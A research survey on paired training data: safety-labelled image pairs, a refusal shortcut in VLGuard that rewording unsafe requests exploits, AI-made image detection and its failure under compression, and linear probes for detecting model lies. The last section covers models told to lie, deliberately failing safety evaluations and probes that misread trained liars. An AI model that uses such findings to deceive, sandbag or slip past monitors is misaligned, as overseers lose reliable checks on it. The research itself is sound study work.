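Image-editing models made it possible to change one detail of a photograph and leave the rest nearly intact. Helbling and colleagues used one to build *SafetyPairs*, in which the picture alone decides the label under a written policy. Their procedure has six steps:

1. They take an unsafe image from LlavaGuard, an existing dataset that supplies a safety policy and a rationale explaining why the image violates it.
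2. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, writes a caption. It also receives the policy, so that the caption covers the details that matter for safety.
3. GPT-4o uses the caption, rationale and policy to write a short edit instruction, such as "Replace the lit cigarette with a pencil" for a picture of a child smoking in a classroom.
4. An image-editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext, carries out the instruction four times with different random starting points.
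5. GPT-4o answers about five yes-or-no questions about each result. Some check that the intended detail changed, and others check that the rest of the scene stayed the same. One wrong answer is enough to reject the edit.
6. The researchers inspect the edits that remain.

If none of the four edits passes the questions, the system tries again with a new instruction, for up to three attempts in total. The questions cover visible facts, such as whether the child is holding a pencil, but never whether the picture is safe, because the researchers wanted to test vision-language models on that judgement.

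The automatic questions filtered out 72% of the edits, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest. That left about 22% of the edits, some of which were different edits of the same image. The result was 1,510 pairs, made in about three days on four high-end graphics processors. Helbling and colleagues say the main limit on making more pairs is the supply of unsafe images with rationales.

They edited only from unsafe to safe. An unsafe image usually has one offending detail, such as blood or a weapon, while a safe image could become unsafe in many ways. They also found that edits in this direction looked more realistic, and the system never creates a new harmful image.

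Some of the "safe" labels could be wrong. In one sample edit given to GPT-4o, a masked attacker with a knife has cornered a frightened man in an alley, and the suggested instruction is to replace the knife with a baseball bat. The edited picture would still show an attack, which the policy forbids, yet it would pass the two sample questions, about whether the attacker is holding a knife and whether he is holding a bat. Helbling and colleagues say that in their own inspection they checked that each edit followed its instruction. If they checked nothing else, they would have accepted this picture as safe.

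### What paired images reveal as a test

Helbling and colleagues gave eight vision-language models one image at a time, together with the policy, and asked whether the image violated it. They report that accuracy and F1 were about 5 points lower than on a balanced sample of LlavaGuard, but the scores in their table give average drops of 3.3 points in accuracy and 4.3 in F1. GPT-4o had the largest drop in accuracy, 5.0 points, and LLaVA 1.5 had the smallest, 0.2 points.

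The published scores also make it possible to separate missed danger from false alarms:

| Average over eight models | LlavaGuard | SafetyPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.0% | 65.7% |
| Unsafe images recognized | 51.6% | 43.8% |
| Safe images wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 12.5% |

The whole drop comes from the unsafe images, which nobody had edited. The edited safe images caused no more false alarms than LlavaGuard's ordinary safe images. Since the models saw each image alone, pairing an unsafe image with a safe one can't have made it harder to recognize. The likely explanation is selection, since an image could enter SafetyPairs only if a small edit removed the danger, which favours images where the danger is a small detail.

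A model that judged pictures by their general setting, such as a dark alley, would flag many of the edited images as unsafe, because removing the weapon leaves the setting unchanged. The models flagged edited images no more often than ordinary safe images. Their most common error on a pair was to call both images safe. LLaVA 1.5 also made more errors on pairs that its image encoder represented as very similar, so some of these errors probably come from failing to detect the difference.

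*MiSCHiEF* (Banerjee, Madi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of pictures and captions to examine this kind of failure. Its safety set has 190 pairs, one of which contrasts a woman plugging a lamp into an outlet with a woman plugging in a fork. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the captions, an image generator from OpenAI drew one picture and edited it to make the other, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Both pictures are therefore synthetic, whereas SafetyPairs combines existing images with edited ones. Another 279 pairs concern cultural differences, such as clothing, and have no safety label.

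In one task, a model saw one picture and one caption and had to decide whether they matched. The table gives the share of captions that the models accepted in the safety set, averaged over the four open models (versions of Qwen, InternVL, Phi and LLaVA):

| Caption | Open models, safe picture | Open models, unsafe picture | GPT-4o, safe picture | GPT-4o, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the safe scene | 74% | 62% | 83% | 11% |
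| Describes the unsafe scene | 20% | 73% | 17% | 78% |

The open models' answers depended strongly on the picture when the caption described the danger, but they accepted captions describing the harmless version almost as often for the unsafe picture as for the safe one. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that models are better at confirming correct captions than at rejecting wrong ones. In the safety set, the open models mainly struggled to reject harmless descriptions of dangerous scenes, an error that would matter for a system that monitors a home for hazards. These results are averages, and the models differed widely. InternVL accepted the safe caption more often for the unsafe picture than for the safe one.

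In another task, the models had to match both pictures in a pair with their captions. GPT-4o succeeded on 58% of the safety pairs, although it chose the right picture for a single caption 93% of the time. If each caption must go with a different picture, matching one correctly also determines the other, so the lower score probably reflects difficulty in handling four items at once. The paper gives 25% as the chance level, but under that same condition guessing would be right half the time.

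Neither SafetyPairs nor *MiSCHiEF* shows where the errors came from. Helbling and colleagues did not train the eight models on their data, and the models' own training sets are far too large and varied for the errors to be attributed to one confound. *MiSCHiEF* also has no full human baseline. Tests like these can identify pairs that a model fails to distinguish, but only a training experiment can show whether paired images would help as training data.

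### SafetyPairs as training data

Helbling and colleagues took between 2 and 32 LlavaGuard images per class, edited the unsafe ones to make them safe, and added the edited images to the training set. They then trained linear probes for each safety category on representations from four image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, InternViT and DINOv2). On held-out LlavaGuard images, probes trained with the added images had higher F1 scores and AUC than probes trained on unpaired images.

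The experiment's design makes it hard to attribute the gain to pairing. With 32 images per class, a probe trained without edited images sees 64 images. If each unsafe image gains one edited partner, the probe trained with edits sees 96, two-thirds of them safe. Helbling and colleagues describe no baseline trained with the same number of extra unpaired images. The extra data could therefore explain some of the gain, and the new class balance could explain some of the change in F1. In Huang and colleagues' inference experiments, the benefit of edited examples disappeared when the comparison set was equally large.

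An equal-sized baseline would only partly show whether the method is useful in practice. Unsafe images are harder to collect than safe ones, and this method adds only safe images. A team could probably find 32 ordinary safe photographs with little effort, so the edited images are worth making only if a probe learns something from their close match to the unsafe ones that it wouldn't learn from ordinary photographs.

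The edits also go in only one direction, from unsafe to safe, so any trace they leave, such as slightly smoothed textures, would appear only on images labelled "safe". So few training examples do little to stop a probe from relying on that trace.

Testing on held-out LlavaGuard images limits this concern but does not remove it. Those images have not gone through the editing model, so recognizing its marks can't improve a probe's score on them. If the probes do better on these images, they have learned something besides the marks, even if only a better threshold. But they may have learned the marks as well, and a rule that treats edited images as safe would not lower their scores on a test without edited images. That rule could let through an unsafe picture altered with an editing model. The UnsafeBench results showed that filters already treat real and generated images differently.

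Editing something irrelevant in an unsafe image, such as the colour of a wall, and keeping its unsafe label would directly test whether the probe depends on traces of editing. If it does, it would classify the edited image as safe. The held-out images also do not test performance on a new source, because they come from LlavaGuard, like the training images.

### Shortcuts in the question

When a user asks a chatbot about a picture, the shortcut may depend only on the question. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, found such a shortcut in VLGuard, a dataset for training vision-language models to refuse unsafe requests. More than 80% of its safe questions begin with "what", and only unsafe ones begin with "share". The opening word is a poor guide to whether a request is harmful, since most requests can begin with either word.

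The researchers tested models by rewriting each request to start with a different word but keep its meaning. An unsafe request and its rewrite form a label-preserving pair, as do a safe request and its rewrite. For the unsafe requests, they made three rewrites beginning with "What" and counted the attack as successful if any of them produced an unsafe answer. For the safe requests, they made one rewrite beginning with "Share". The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

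| Training | Unsafe requests answered, original wording | Unsafe requests answered, "What" | Safe requests refused, original wording | Safe requests refused, "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuned on VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

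Fine-tuning on VLGuard appeared to solve the problem when requests kept their original wording. When the requests were reworded, the model answered more than half of the unsafe ones and refused nearly all the safe ones. Giving an attacker three attempts instead of one explains little of the increase, because rewrites without "What" remained ineffective. Hiding the word "What" from the model also made it more likely to refuse. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, since the researchers found the correlation in the data and then changed the model's answers by changing the word.

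Their remedy is machine unlearning, which tries to remove a model's ability to produce harmful material instead of teaching it to refuse. RMU pushes the model's internal representation **h** of unsafe data towards a random vector **v**, using the loss

‖**h** − *c***v**‖²

where *c* is a constant. NPO trains the model to give the unsafe data a lower probability than it did before. Both methods also train on safe examples to preserve normal behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that unlearning avoids the shortcut because it doesn't associate unsafe requests with refusals as labels.

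The table largely supports them, but the shortcut may remain. Unlearning still requires someone to divide the data into requests to forget and requests to keep, and the opening word still predicts a request's group. That could explain why rewording still raised both error rates, though by much less.

Unlearned models also often give irrelevant answers to unsafe requests instead of refusing them. After RMU, the model refused only 4.8% of the unsafe requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0%. After NPO, it refused 51.1% and gave irrelevant answers to 46.4%. An irrelevant answer prevents harm, but it doesn't tell the user that the model has declined, so someone with a legitimate reason to ask would have no explanation. RMU also lowered accuracy on VQAv2, the balanced dataset from Goyal and colleagues, from 78.5% to 77.0%.

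The study did not test paired training data. Adding both safe and unsafe requests that begin with "What" and with "Share" would stop those words from indicating whether a request is safe, but this fix only covers words that someone has noticed. Pairing the same question with both a safe and an unsafe picture would make every word in the question uninformative, including words nobody had noticed were a problem.

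### The same request with pictures edited in both directions

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, built a training set on this principle. If a user asks how to set up equipment to shoot a group of people from a distance, a model should help when the picture shows a camera and refuse when it shows a rifle. Of the dataset's 53,101 examples, 20,230 form 10,115 pairs in which the request stays the same and a change in the picture reverses the label.

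A large vision-language model writes the requests and discards any that already look dangerous without a picture. An image-editing model then changes the picture, and three other models judge both versions by majority vote. The system keeps a pair only if one version is safe and the other unsafe. Unlike SafetyPairs, it makes some pairs by removing a danger from an unsafe picture and others by adding a danger to a safe one. Edited pictures therefore appear with both labels, which makes signs of editing less useful for predicting the label. The paper does not give the number of edits in each direction, and if one direction were much more common, signs of editing would still partly predict the label.

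Wu and colleagues also show why earlier training sets may have allowed models to ignore pictures. They asked a model to rate the safety of requests from 1 (least safe) to 5, first without and then with the picture. In two older datasets, SPA-VL and SafeRLHF-V, requests without pictures averaged 2.8 and 2.0, both on the unsafe side of the scale, and adding the pictures changed those averages by only about 0.2. The paired requests in *ContraSafe-VL* averaged 3.8 without a picture, 4.3 with the safe picture and 2.5 with the unsafe one.

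Training combines the DPO loss, which compares two answers to the same request, with a loss that compares one answer across two pictures. Let *r* be the log-ratio from DPO, which compares an answer's current probability with its probability before this training. For an answer *y*, a question *q*, the picture *m* that the answer suits and the partner picture *m*′, the second loss is

L = −log σ( β [ *r*(*y*; *m*, *q*) − *r*(*y*; *m*′, *q*) ] )

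Any part of *r* that depends only on the question and the answer cancels out. The model can't lower this loss by refusing whenever the word "shoot" appears, because the word appears with both pictures. It has to make a refusal more probable with the rifle than with the camera.

Wu and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured the share of harmless answers to unsafe requests on eight benchmarks. They also trained the same models on four other preference datasets, starting from the same fine-tuned version:

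| Model | Before this project's training | Best other dataset | ContraSafe-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.5% | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80.8% | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.0% | 95.3% | 96.4% |

The lead over the best alternative is 0.8 to 1.4 points. A model that refused everything would also score well on these benchmarks, so the over-refusal results matter more for judging the pairs. Wu and colleagues report a better balance between safety and over-refusal with this dataset than with the others. For Qwen2-VL, over-refusal averaged 6.3% after training on the full dataset.

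Their experiments come closer than Helbling's to testing the effect of the pairs, though only on Qwen2-VL. Removing both the pairs and the loss that compares pictures gave a worse balance, but this doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the objective. In a more informative control, they kept the loss and replaced the edited picture in each pair with a random crop of the original. The balance was again worse, so the content of the edited picture appears to matter, not just the presence of a second picture.

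SingGuard-8B and Gemma-4-31B both helped label the pairs and later evaluated the trained models' answers, which limits how far these results can be trusted. SingGuard-8B decided whether the answers were harmless, and Gemma-4-31B identified refusals. If either has a consistent bias, the trained models could learn it from the labels and score higher because of it. Two of the benchmarks, SPA-VL and SafeRLHF-V, also come from collections that supplied training images, although Wu and colleagues found almost no direct overlap.

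The pairs also make up only 38% of the dataset. The other 32,871 requests have no partner with the opposite label, so their wording could still predict whether a model should refuse. Wu and colleagues did not run the test from *Safety Mirage*, which changes the opening words of requests and would have shown whether training on the pairs prevents that shortcut.

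## Matched real and generated images for detecting AI-made pictures

A detector of AI-made pictures classifies an image as coming from a camera or an image generator. It should rely on the traces that a generator leaves in the pixels, which are often too faint for people to see. The subject of the picture doesn't reliably show which it is, since a generator can draw almost anything a camera can photograph. Photographs and generated pictures also tend to differ in more obvious ways, and a detector can learn those differences instead of the traces.

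### File format, size and subject

Photographs usually enter a dataset as JPEG files, whose compression discards fine detail and leaves small marks in the image. Researchers usually save generated images as PNG files, which lose no detail. Photographs also vary in size, while most generators produce one or a few fixed sizes. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared six common datasets and found the difference in compression in all of them.

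They then tested detectors on GenImage, which combines photographs from the ImageNet collection with pictures from eight generators. When they lightly compressed the generated test pictures (JPEG quality 95), average accuracy was 53.9%, because the detectors classified most of these pictures as real. Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so the researchers also compressed real portraits, which have no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney pictures classified 80.5% of the uncompressed portraits as real, 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60, which showed that it was treating JPEG marks as evidence that a picture was real.

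Image size had a similar effect. The detectors resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves marks that depend on the image's original size. Several detectors did worst on photographs close in size to the generated pictures they had trained on.

To remove both confounds, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs with JPEG quality 96 and sides of 450 to 550 pixels. They compressed 512-pixel generated pictures to the same quality and took equal numbers of real and generated images from each ImageNet category. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. The test images kept their original sizes, so the detectors improved without a cue that would still have worked. The exception was a drop of about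 7 points when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open generators, were tested on pictures from Wukong. Wukong's pictures are the same size as Stable Diffusion's, so the drop supports the explanation that the earlier detectors relied on size.

Matching, like reweighting, requires someone to identify each confound, and here it discarded three quarters of the data. Grommelt and colleagues point out that a detector could still use style to distinguish real images from generated ones, because Stable Diffusion was trained on a different collection of images than ImageNet.

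### Copying a photograph through the generator

Another method starts with a real photograph and uses part of the generator to make the matching image. Stable Diffusion and many other generators are latent diffusion models, which contain an autoencoder. Its encoder *E* compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder *D* turns a latent back into pixels. To create a picture, a separate network starts with random noise and removes it step by step until it has a latent. The decoder then produces the final image, so it can leave traces in every picture the model makes.

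Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, skip the noise removal. They take a photograph *x* at its original size, encode it and decode it again at once:

*x*′ = *D*(*E*(*x*))

Each pair consists of a photograph labelled "real" and its copy labelled "generated", and a classifier is trained on both with ordinary cross-entropy. The copy keeps the photograph's subject, layout, colours, size and proportions, but may lose the finest detail or the marks of earlier compression.

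Detecting AI-made images is an unusually clean test of pairing. Unlike an edit by a person or a language model, a known operation makes the generated copy of each photograph, so every photograph has a partner, each label is correct by construction, and researchers can repeat the operation with one setting changed. The detector is supposed to find the marks this operation leaves, whereas such marks were an unwanted clue when an editing model made unsafe pictures safe.

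The definition of "generated" has to be narrow, though. The content of the copy doesn't come from a model, and a detector trained this way would also flag an ordinary photograph that someone had passed through an autoencoder. It is also an empirical question whether the detector learns marks that complete generators leave too, or only some side effect of copying.

### Copies compared with newly generated pictures

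Rajan and colleagues copied 179,257 photographs and compared their detector with an earlier one by Corvi and colleagues, which used the same photo collections and type of network. The generated pictures used to train the earlier detector were made from photo captions and all measured 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the photographs were larger. Training cropped each image at random and resized the crop to 256 pixels, which shrank many of the photographs but only enlarged the generated pictures.

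The earlier detector learned this difference. The researchers took 500 photographs and 500 Stable Diffusion pictures, all 512 pixels wide, and resized them to between 128 and 1,024 pixels. Shrinking a generated picture soon made the earlier detector classify it as real, and enlarging a photograph made it more likely to be classified as generated. The detector trained on copies was much steadier, failing only when the pictures became very small.

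The next test used pictures from six generators or families of generators, first unchanged and then with random compression, resizing, blurring and colour changes. In the table below, the columns for generated pictures show averages across the six.

| Training data | Generated pictures detected, unchanged | Generated pictures detected, processed | Photographs recognized, processed |
|---|---|---|---|
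| Pictures generated from captions | 96.4% | 55.7% | 98.4% |
| Copies | 98.8% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| Copies, with partners in the same batch | 99.7% | 80.4% | 99.5% |

For the bottom row, the researchers put each photograph and its copy in the same training batch and cropped both identically. The loss was still cross-entropy, so keeping each pair together seems to help a little even without a loss term that compares the two images.

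Training on copies also required less data. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated pictures, a detector trained on copies caught 83.4% of generated pictures at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 46.5% for the caption-based method. With 100,000 of each, the detection rates were 99.7% and 95.8%. Edited inference items had shown no such advantage over the same number of unedited ones. A likely reason is that the trace differs little between pictures, while the features that determine an inference label vary from sentence to sentence.

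To test how much the subject of the training images matters, Rajan and colleagues replaced the photographs with 100,000 abstract images drawn by short graphics programs. A detector trained on these and their copies found over 98% of unprocessed pictures from each generator, but it also wrongly flagged 15% of real photographs. Rajan and colleagues stress that it detected more of the processed generated pictures than the caption-based detector did. However, it also flagged 25% of processed photographs, compared with 2% for the caption-based detector, and its average accuracy across real and generated images was lower, at about 69% versus 76%. A detector can learn the trace from abstract images, but it still needs photographs to learn what real ones look like.

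### Closer copies and more varied ones

In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) asked whether copies should also go through the noise-removal steps. For their detector, B-Free, they used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 made for inpainting, or filling in a selected part of an image. With nothing selected, the model regenerates the whole photograph with the same content, and the result contains traces of the complete process.

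The researchers also made generated partners that match the photographs less closely. The model replaced an object in the photograph with another of the same kind, and in some versions the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere else. The most varied training set added objects of different kinds, along with noise, rescaling and other alterations. The full dataset has 51,517 photographs and six generated versions of each.

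The table averages results over seven generators and pictures from three social platforms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real images and the accuracy on generated images.

| Generated training images | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Made from captions | 0.935 | 61.9% |
| Autoencoder copies | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| Regenerated copies | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| Autoencoder copies, plus replaced objects | 0.955 | 83.9% |
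| Regenerated copies, plus replaced objects | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| The same, with the most varied alterations | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Copying raised balanced accuracy by 18.8 points but AUC by only 0.011. The caption-based detector already gave most generated pictures higher scores than photographs, but the scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold. On pictures from FLUX, a newer generator, its AUC was 0.946 and its balanced accuracy was 51.5%. A team could have moved the threshold using sample pictures from FLUX, but it would have no such samples from an unknown generator. The gain from copying therefore matters in practice, though it is weaker evidence about the features the detector learned than the accuracy figures suggest.

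Regeneration alone barely changed average accuracy. It raised accuracy on Adobe's Firefly from 62.1% to 89.7% but lowered it by 8 to 11 points on each social platform. Most of the later improvement came when the researchers added less closely matched partners. Replacing objects gives the detector more variety, and restoring the background forces it to find the trace in only part of an image. The experiment can't separate those two effects.

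### A mismatch that people cannot see

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, questioned whether copies match their originals as closely as they appear to. An image can be described as a sum of patterns, with low frequencies for broad areas of colour and high frequencies for sharp edges and fine texture. JPEG compression weakens the high frequencies in photographs. Chen and colleagues found that the autoencoder partly restored them, so copies had more high-frequency content than their originals. This difference is a confound because an uncompressed photograph would also have more high-frequency content.

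They first showed that a detector could exploit the difference. SAFE, an existing detector that relies on frequencies, flagged 93% of copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed the highest frequencies. Removing them may also have removed some of the decoder's genuine trace, so this result is only suggestive. Training a detector on better-matched copies is a stronger test. Their procedure, dual data alignment, has three steps:

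1. Copy the photograph through the autoencoder.
2. Replace the copy's high-frequency components with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel, using a random proportion *r*:

*x*ₘᵢₓ = *r* · *x*ₚₕₒₜₒ + (1 − *r*) · *x*꜀ₒₚᵧ

The researchers trained the same network with the same settings on plain copies and on aligned copies. The scores are balanced accuracies, and the WildRF scores are averages across its three social platforms.

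| Test set | Plain copies | Aligned copies |
|---|---|---|
| DRCT-2M (versions of Stable Diffusion) | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| GenImage | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster (nine generators) | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| WildRF (social platforms) | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| Chameleon (images from the web) | 62.8% | 74.3% |

Since only the partners changed, closer matching probably caused the gains, although the comparison introduces the frequency and blending steps at the same time. Blending also weakens whatever trace remains, so the detector must learn to recognize a fainter signal. Guillaro's restored backgrounds make the task harder in a similar way, which may explain why closer partners and more varied ones both helped, even though the two changes seem opposite.

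### Confounds that copying adds

Rajan and colleagues found another mismatch in their own data. Some of their photographs had been WebP files, which have distinctive compression marks that the copies didn't fully reproduce, so the detector learned to associate those marks with real photographs. When the researchers compressed generated pictures as WebP files, the detector's scores dropped sharply and it began to miss them. The detector trained on abstract images was much less affected because those images had never been compressed.

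Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, notes that a copy is smoother than its original, so a detector can learn to flag any soft photograph. This seems to contradict the extra high frequencies that Chen and colleagues found, but both could be right. An autoencoder may smooth real texture while adding fine patterns, and the balance may depend on how heavily the photograph was compressed.

Pandey's remedy combines the two kinds of pair. Each photograph gets a copy labelled "generated" and a version labelled "real" that is blurred just enough to match the copy's average pixel error. The photograph and its blurred version form a label-preserving pair, which teaches the detector to ignore the loss of detail. All three images then go through JPEG compression at the same quality. Without the blurred versions, the detector wrongly flagged 13% to 40% of degraded photographs as generated.

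Trained on only 5,000 photographs and no generated pictures, this detector found 87.5% of GenImage's generated pictures at a false-positive rate of 5%, about 2 points better than a detector trained on 162,000 photographs and 162,000 generated pictures. However, Pandey had used some GenImage test pictures to choose which of the network's layers the detector would use. On Synthbuster, which Pandey did not use for that choice, the result depended on how the test photographs were matched in size to the generated pictures. Pandey's detector led by 4.4 points when the photographs were shrunk and trailed by 9.7 when they were cropped. Shrinking and cropping alter photographs differently, so even careful size matching can affect which detector looks better.

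### Generators with different traces

Training on copied images teaches a detector the trace of one decoder, and other generators may leave different traces. Pandey tested this without training a detector, by measuring how much a picture changes when it passes through an autoencoder. A picture changes very little if that autoencoder's decoder produced it, whereas a photograph changes more. This measure caught 94% to 100% of pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, at a false-positive rate of 5%, when it used the exact decoder that produced them. It caught 7% to 42% when it used nearly identical versions of those decoders.

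Trained detectors can be less specific, but they have the same weakness. The two detectors that Rajan and colleagues trained on copies detected only 9.6% and 25.9% of FLUX pictures. FLUX's latents have 16 channels, compared with four in most versions of Stable Diffusion. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025), which repeated part of this work, also found that detectors trained with one autoencoder performed poorly on images from generators that use another.

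Later training methods did much better on FLUX using partners made only by Stable Diffusion 2.1. B-Free's balanced accuracy was 92.3%, and Chen's detector found 87.0% of FLUX pictures, compared with 64.0% when it trained on plain copies. The studies used different test pictures, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Rajan's, but they suggest that a detector can learn something several decoders share. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on a generator that makes images in a completely different way.

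Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, made some copies of real images with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and others with SRGAN, a network that restores detail to degraded photographs. SRGAN is related to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator. Detectors trained on the autoencoder copies did better on diffusion models, and those trained on the SRGAN copies did better on GANs. A single detector trained on both did not reliably combine their strengths.

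Li and colleagues blame conflicting training updates, but their measurements show a milder problem. The two kinds of copy pushed the network in largely unrelated directions (an average cosine of 0.015), and in opposing directions in only 14 of 50 batches. To fix this, they train a separate expert on each kind of copy, freeze both, and train a small component to combine them.

### Images found online

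Social platforms shrink and recompress images, which can erase a faint trace. In Pandey's tests, the detectors trained on copies lost 19 to 27 points after a mild blur, or after a single resize followed by JPEG compression. A detector that relied more on the content of the picture lost at most 8. Successful pairing has this drawback because it removes subject and style as clues, and these may survive compression better than the trace does.

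Guillaro and colleagues tested detectors on 1,400 real and generated images that had gone viral, including many reposted versions. Accuracy dropped after one day, and most detectors then stayed below 70%. B-Free was still about 92% accurate many days after the first post, probably because its training included many alterations. *HEDGE* (2026) reports that REM, another detector trained on reconstructed photographs, had a balanced accuracy of 84.2% under several severe distortions at once.

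Partly edited photographs pose a different problem, because inpainting with a latent diffusion model passes the entire picture through the decoder and leaves a trace even in areas the user didn't edit. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that when the original pixels were pasted back outside the edited area, the performance of fourteen detectors and two commercial services fell towards chance, although the generated object was still there. Copying whole photographs trains a detector on this picture-wide trace, while Guillaro's paired images with restored backgrounds prepare it for local edits.

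Collections of online images also have confounds. Pandey found that every photograph in Chameleon is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 generated pictures is. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by checking the width, but it would not learn this shortcut from pairs of equal size. WildRF draws its images from hashtags such as #photography and #midjourney (listed in *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026)), so its real and generated pictures may also differ in subject and style. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) adds that pictures from AI-art communities tend to showcase a generator's abilities, unlike the forgeries that circulate as news.

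In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 pictures from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026 and matched them with real images on similar topics. Most of the 15 released detectors they tested were close to 50% accurate, usually because they classified nearly every image as real. Their own network reached 88.5%, but it was trained on pictures from the same 26 generators. None of the 15 detectors was trained on reconstruction pairs, so the benchmark doesn't show whether those pairs would have helped.

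## Contrasting instructions for probes that detect lying

One influential way of training lie-detecting probes keeps the answer fixed and changes the instruction before it. It does so because the same sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a play, so no known operation reliably turns an honest answer into a lie. Photographs are easier to pair, since a known operation turns a photograph into a generated copy whose label is certain.

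### What counts as a lie

A linear probe scores the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) along a learned direction, **w**. Finding a direction that separates lies from honest answers requires labeled examples of both.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the definition that an AI lies if it states something it believes to be false. A false statement is therefore not necessarily a lie, since the model may be wrong. The model's beliefs are also hard to determine, because a model that normally says the Moon landing happened will deny it when told to play a conspiracy theorist.

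The easiest way to collect examples of lying is to instruct a model to lie. In these examples, the model receives an instruction to deceive, plays a dishonest character, says something false and obeys its instructions, all at once. A probe trained on them can learn any one of these features in place of the others. A model that hides its own mistake from a user may have only some of these features.

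Researchers also disagree about which cases a probe should flag. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement made in character as a lie, because the reader receives the same misinformation either way. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, expect AI developers to prefer probes that ignore harmless role-play, so flagging it would be a false alarm by their standard.

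### One statement after two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, adapted a set of instruction pairs from Zou and colleagues. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take a true statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Write two system prompts that tell the model to pretend to be an honest person or a dishonest person making statements about the world.
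3. Insert the statement after each prompt as if it were the model's own answer.
4. Record the activations at the statement's tokens, leaving out the last five.
5. Train a logistic regression to predict which of the two prompts came first.

The probe receives only the activations at the statement's tokens, because the word "dishonest" in the instruction would reveal the label. It can still distinguish the two cases because a language model computes the activations at each token from all the text before it. The statement's words are identical in both cases, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

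The last five tokens are left out because they determine how the sentence ends. After "The blue whale is the", the model could still continue with "largest" or "smallest", so under the dishonest instruction its activations may represent an intention to finish falsely. Once "largest" appears, the statement is true under either instruction, and the example labeled dishonest no longer contains a lie. Both members of a pair state the same fact, so its truth can't predict the label. The main benefit of the cut therefore can't be the one Natarajan and colleagues give, which is that it stops the probe from checking whether the fact is true.

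*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that these probes reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading or deliberately failing a safety evaluation. But they sometimes flagged completely honest responses, and in later tests they often flagged fiction and role-play too.

### What the pair leaves in

The simplest probe shows what a pair removes and what it leaves. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe the difference-of-means method, which subtracts the average honest activation from the average dishonest one. With *n* pairs, this equals the average difference within a pair:

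**w** = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ* (**x***ᵢ*⁺ − **x***ᵢ*⁻)

Here **x***ᵢ*⁺ is the activation after the dishonest instruction and **x***ᵢ*⁻ is the activation after the honest one. Subtraction cancels the statement's topic, wording and length. Whatever the instruction changes consistently across pairs stays in **w**.

Suppose an activation had three entries, one each for the topic, having received an instruction to deceive, and intending to deceive. An honest example might be (0.7, 0, 0), and the instructed lie paired with it (0.7, 1, 1). Their difference is (0, 1, 1), so the topic cancels out and the instruction gets the same weight as the intention. Scoring activations by their dot product with this difference gives 0 for honest examples and 2 for instructed lies. A spontaneous lie scores 1, and so does a harmless story that the model writes after an instruction to play a swindler. More pairs of the same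 kind would produce the same direction.

Jayabahu calls this situation *perfect aliasing*. Two possible labels agree on every training example, so it's impossible to tell from the data which of them the probe measures. Jayabahu demonstrated this with a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same.

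Jayabahu used rewards to train a version of Gemma 2 9B to play this game until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained to recover the true value from conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. An AUC that low means the probe ranked almost every case backwards, as it would if it had learned to predict the required answer. When scored on the required answer instead, the same probe had an AUC of 0.994. The low AUC therefore doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

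Testing on more conversations with allies wouldn't expose the problem. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both 100% accurate with allies, but their AUCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

### How much the wording of the instruction matters

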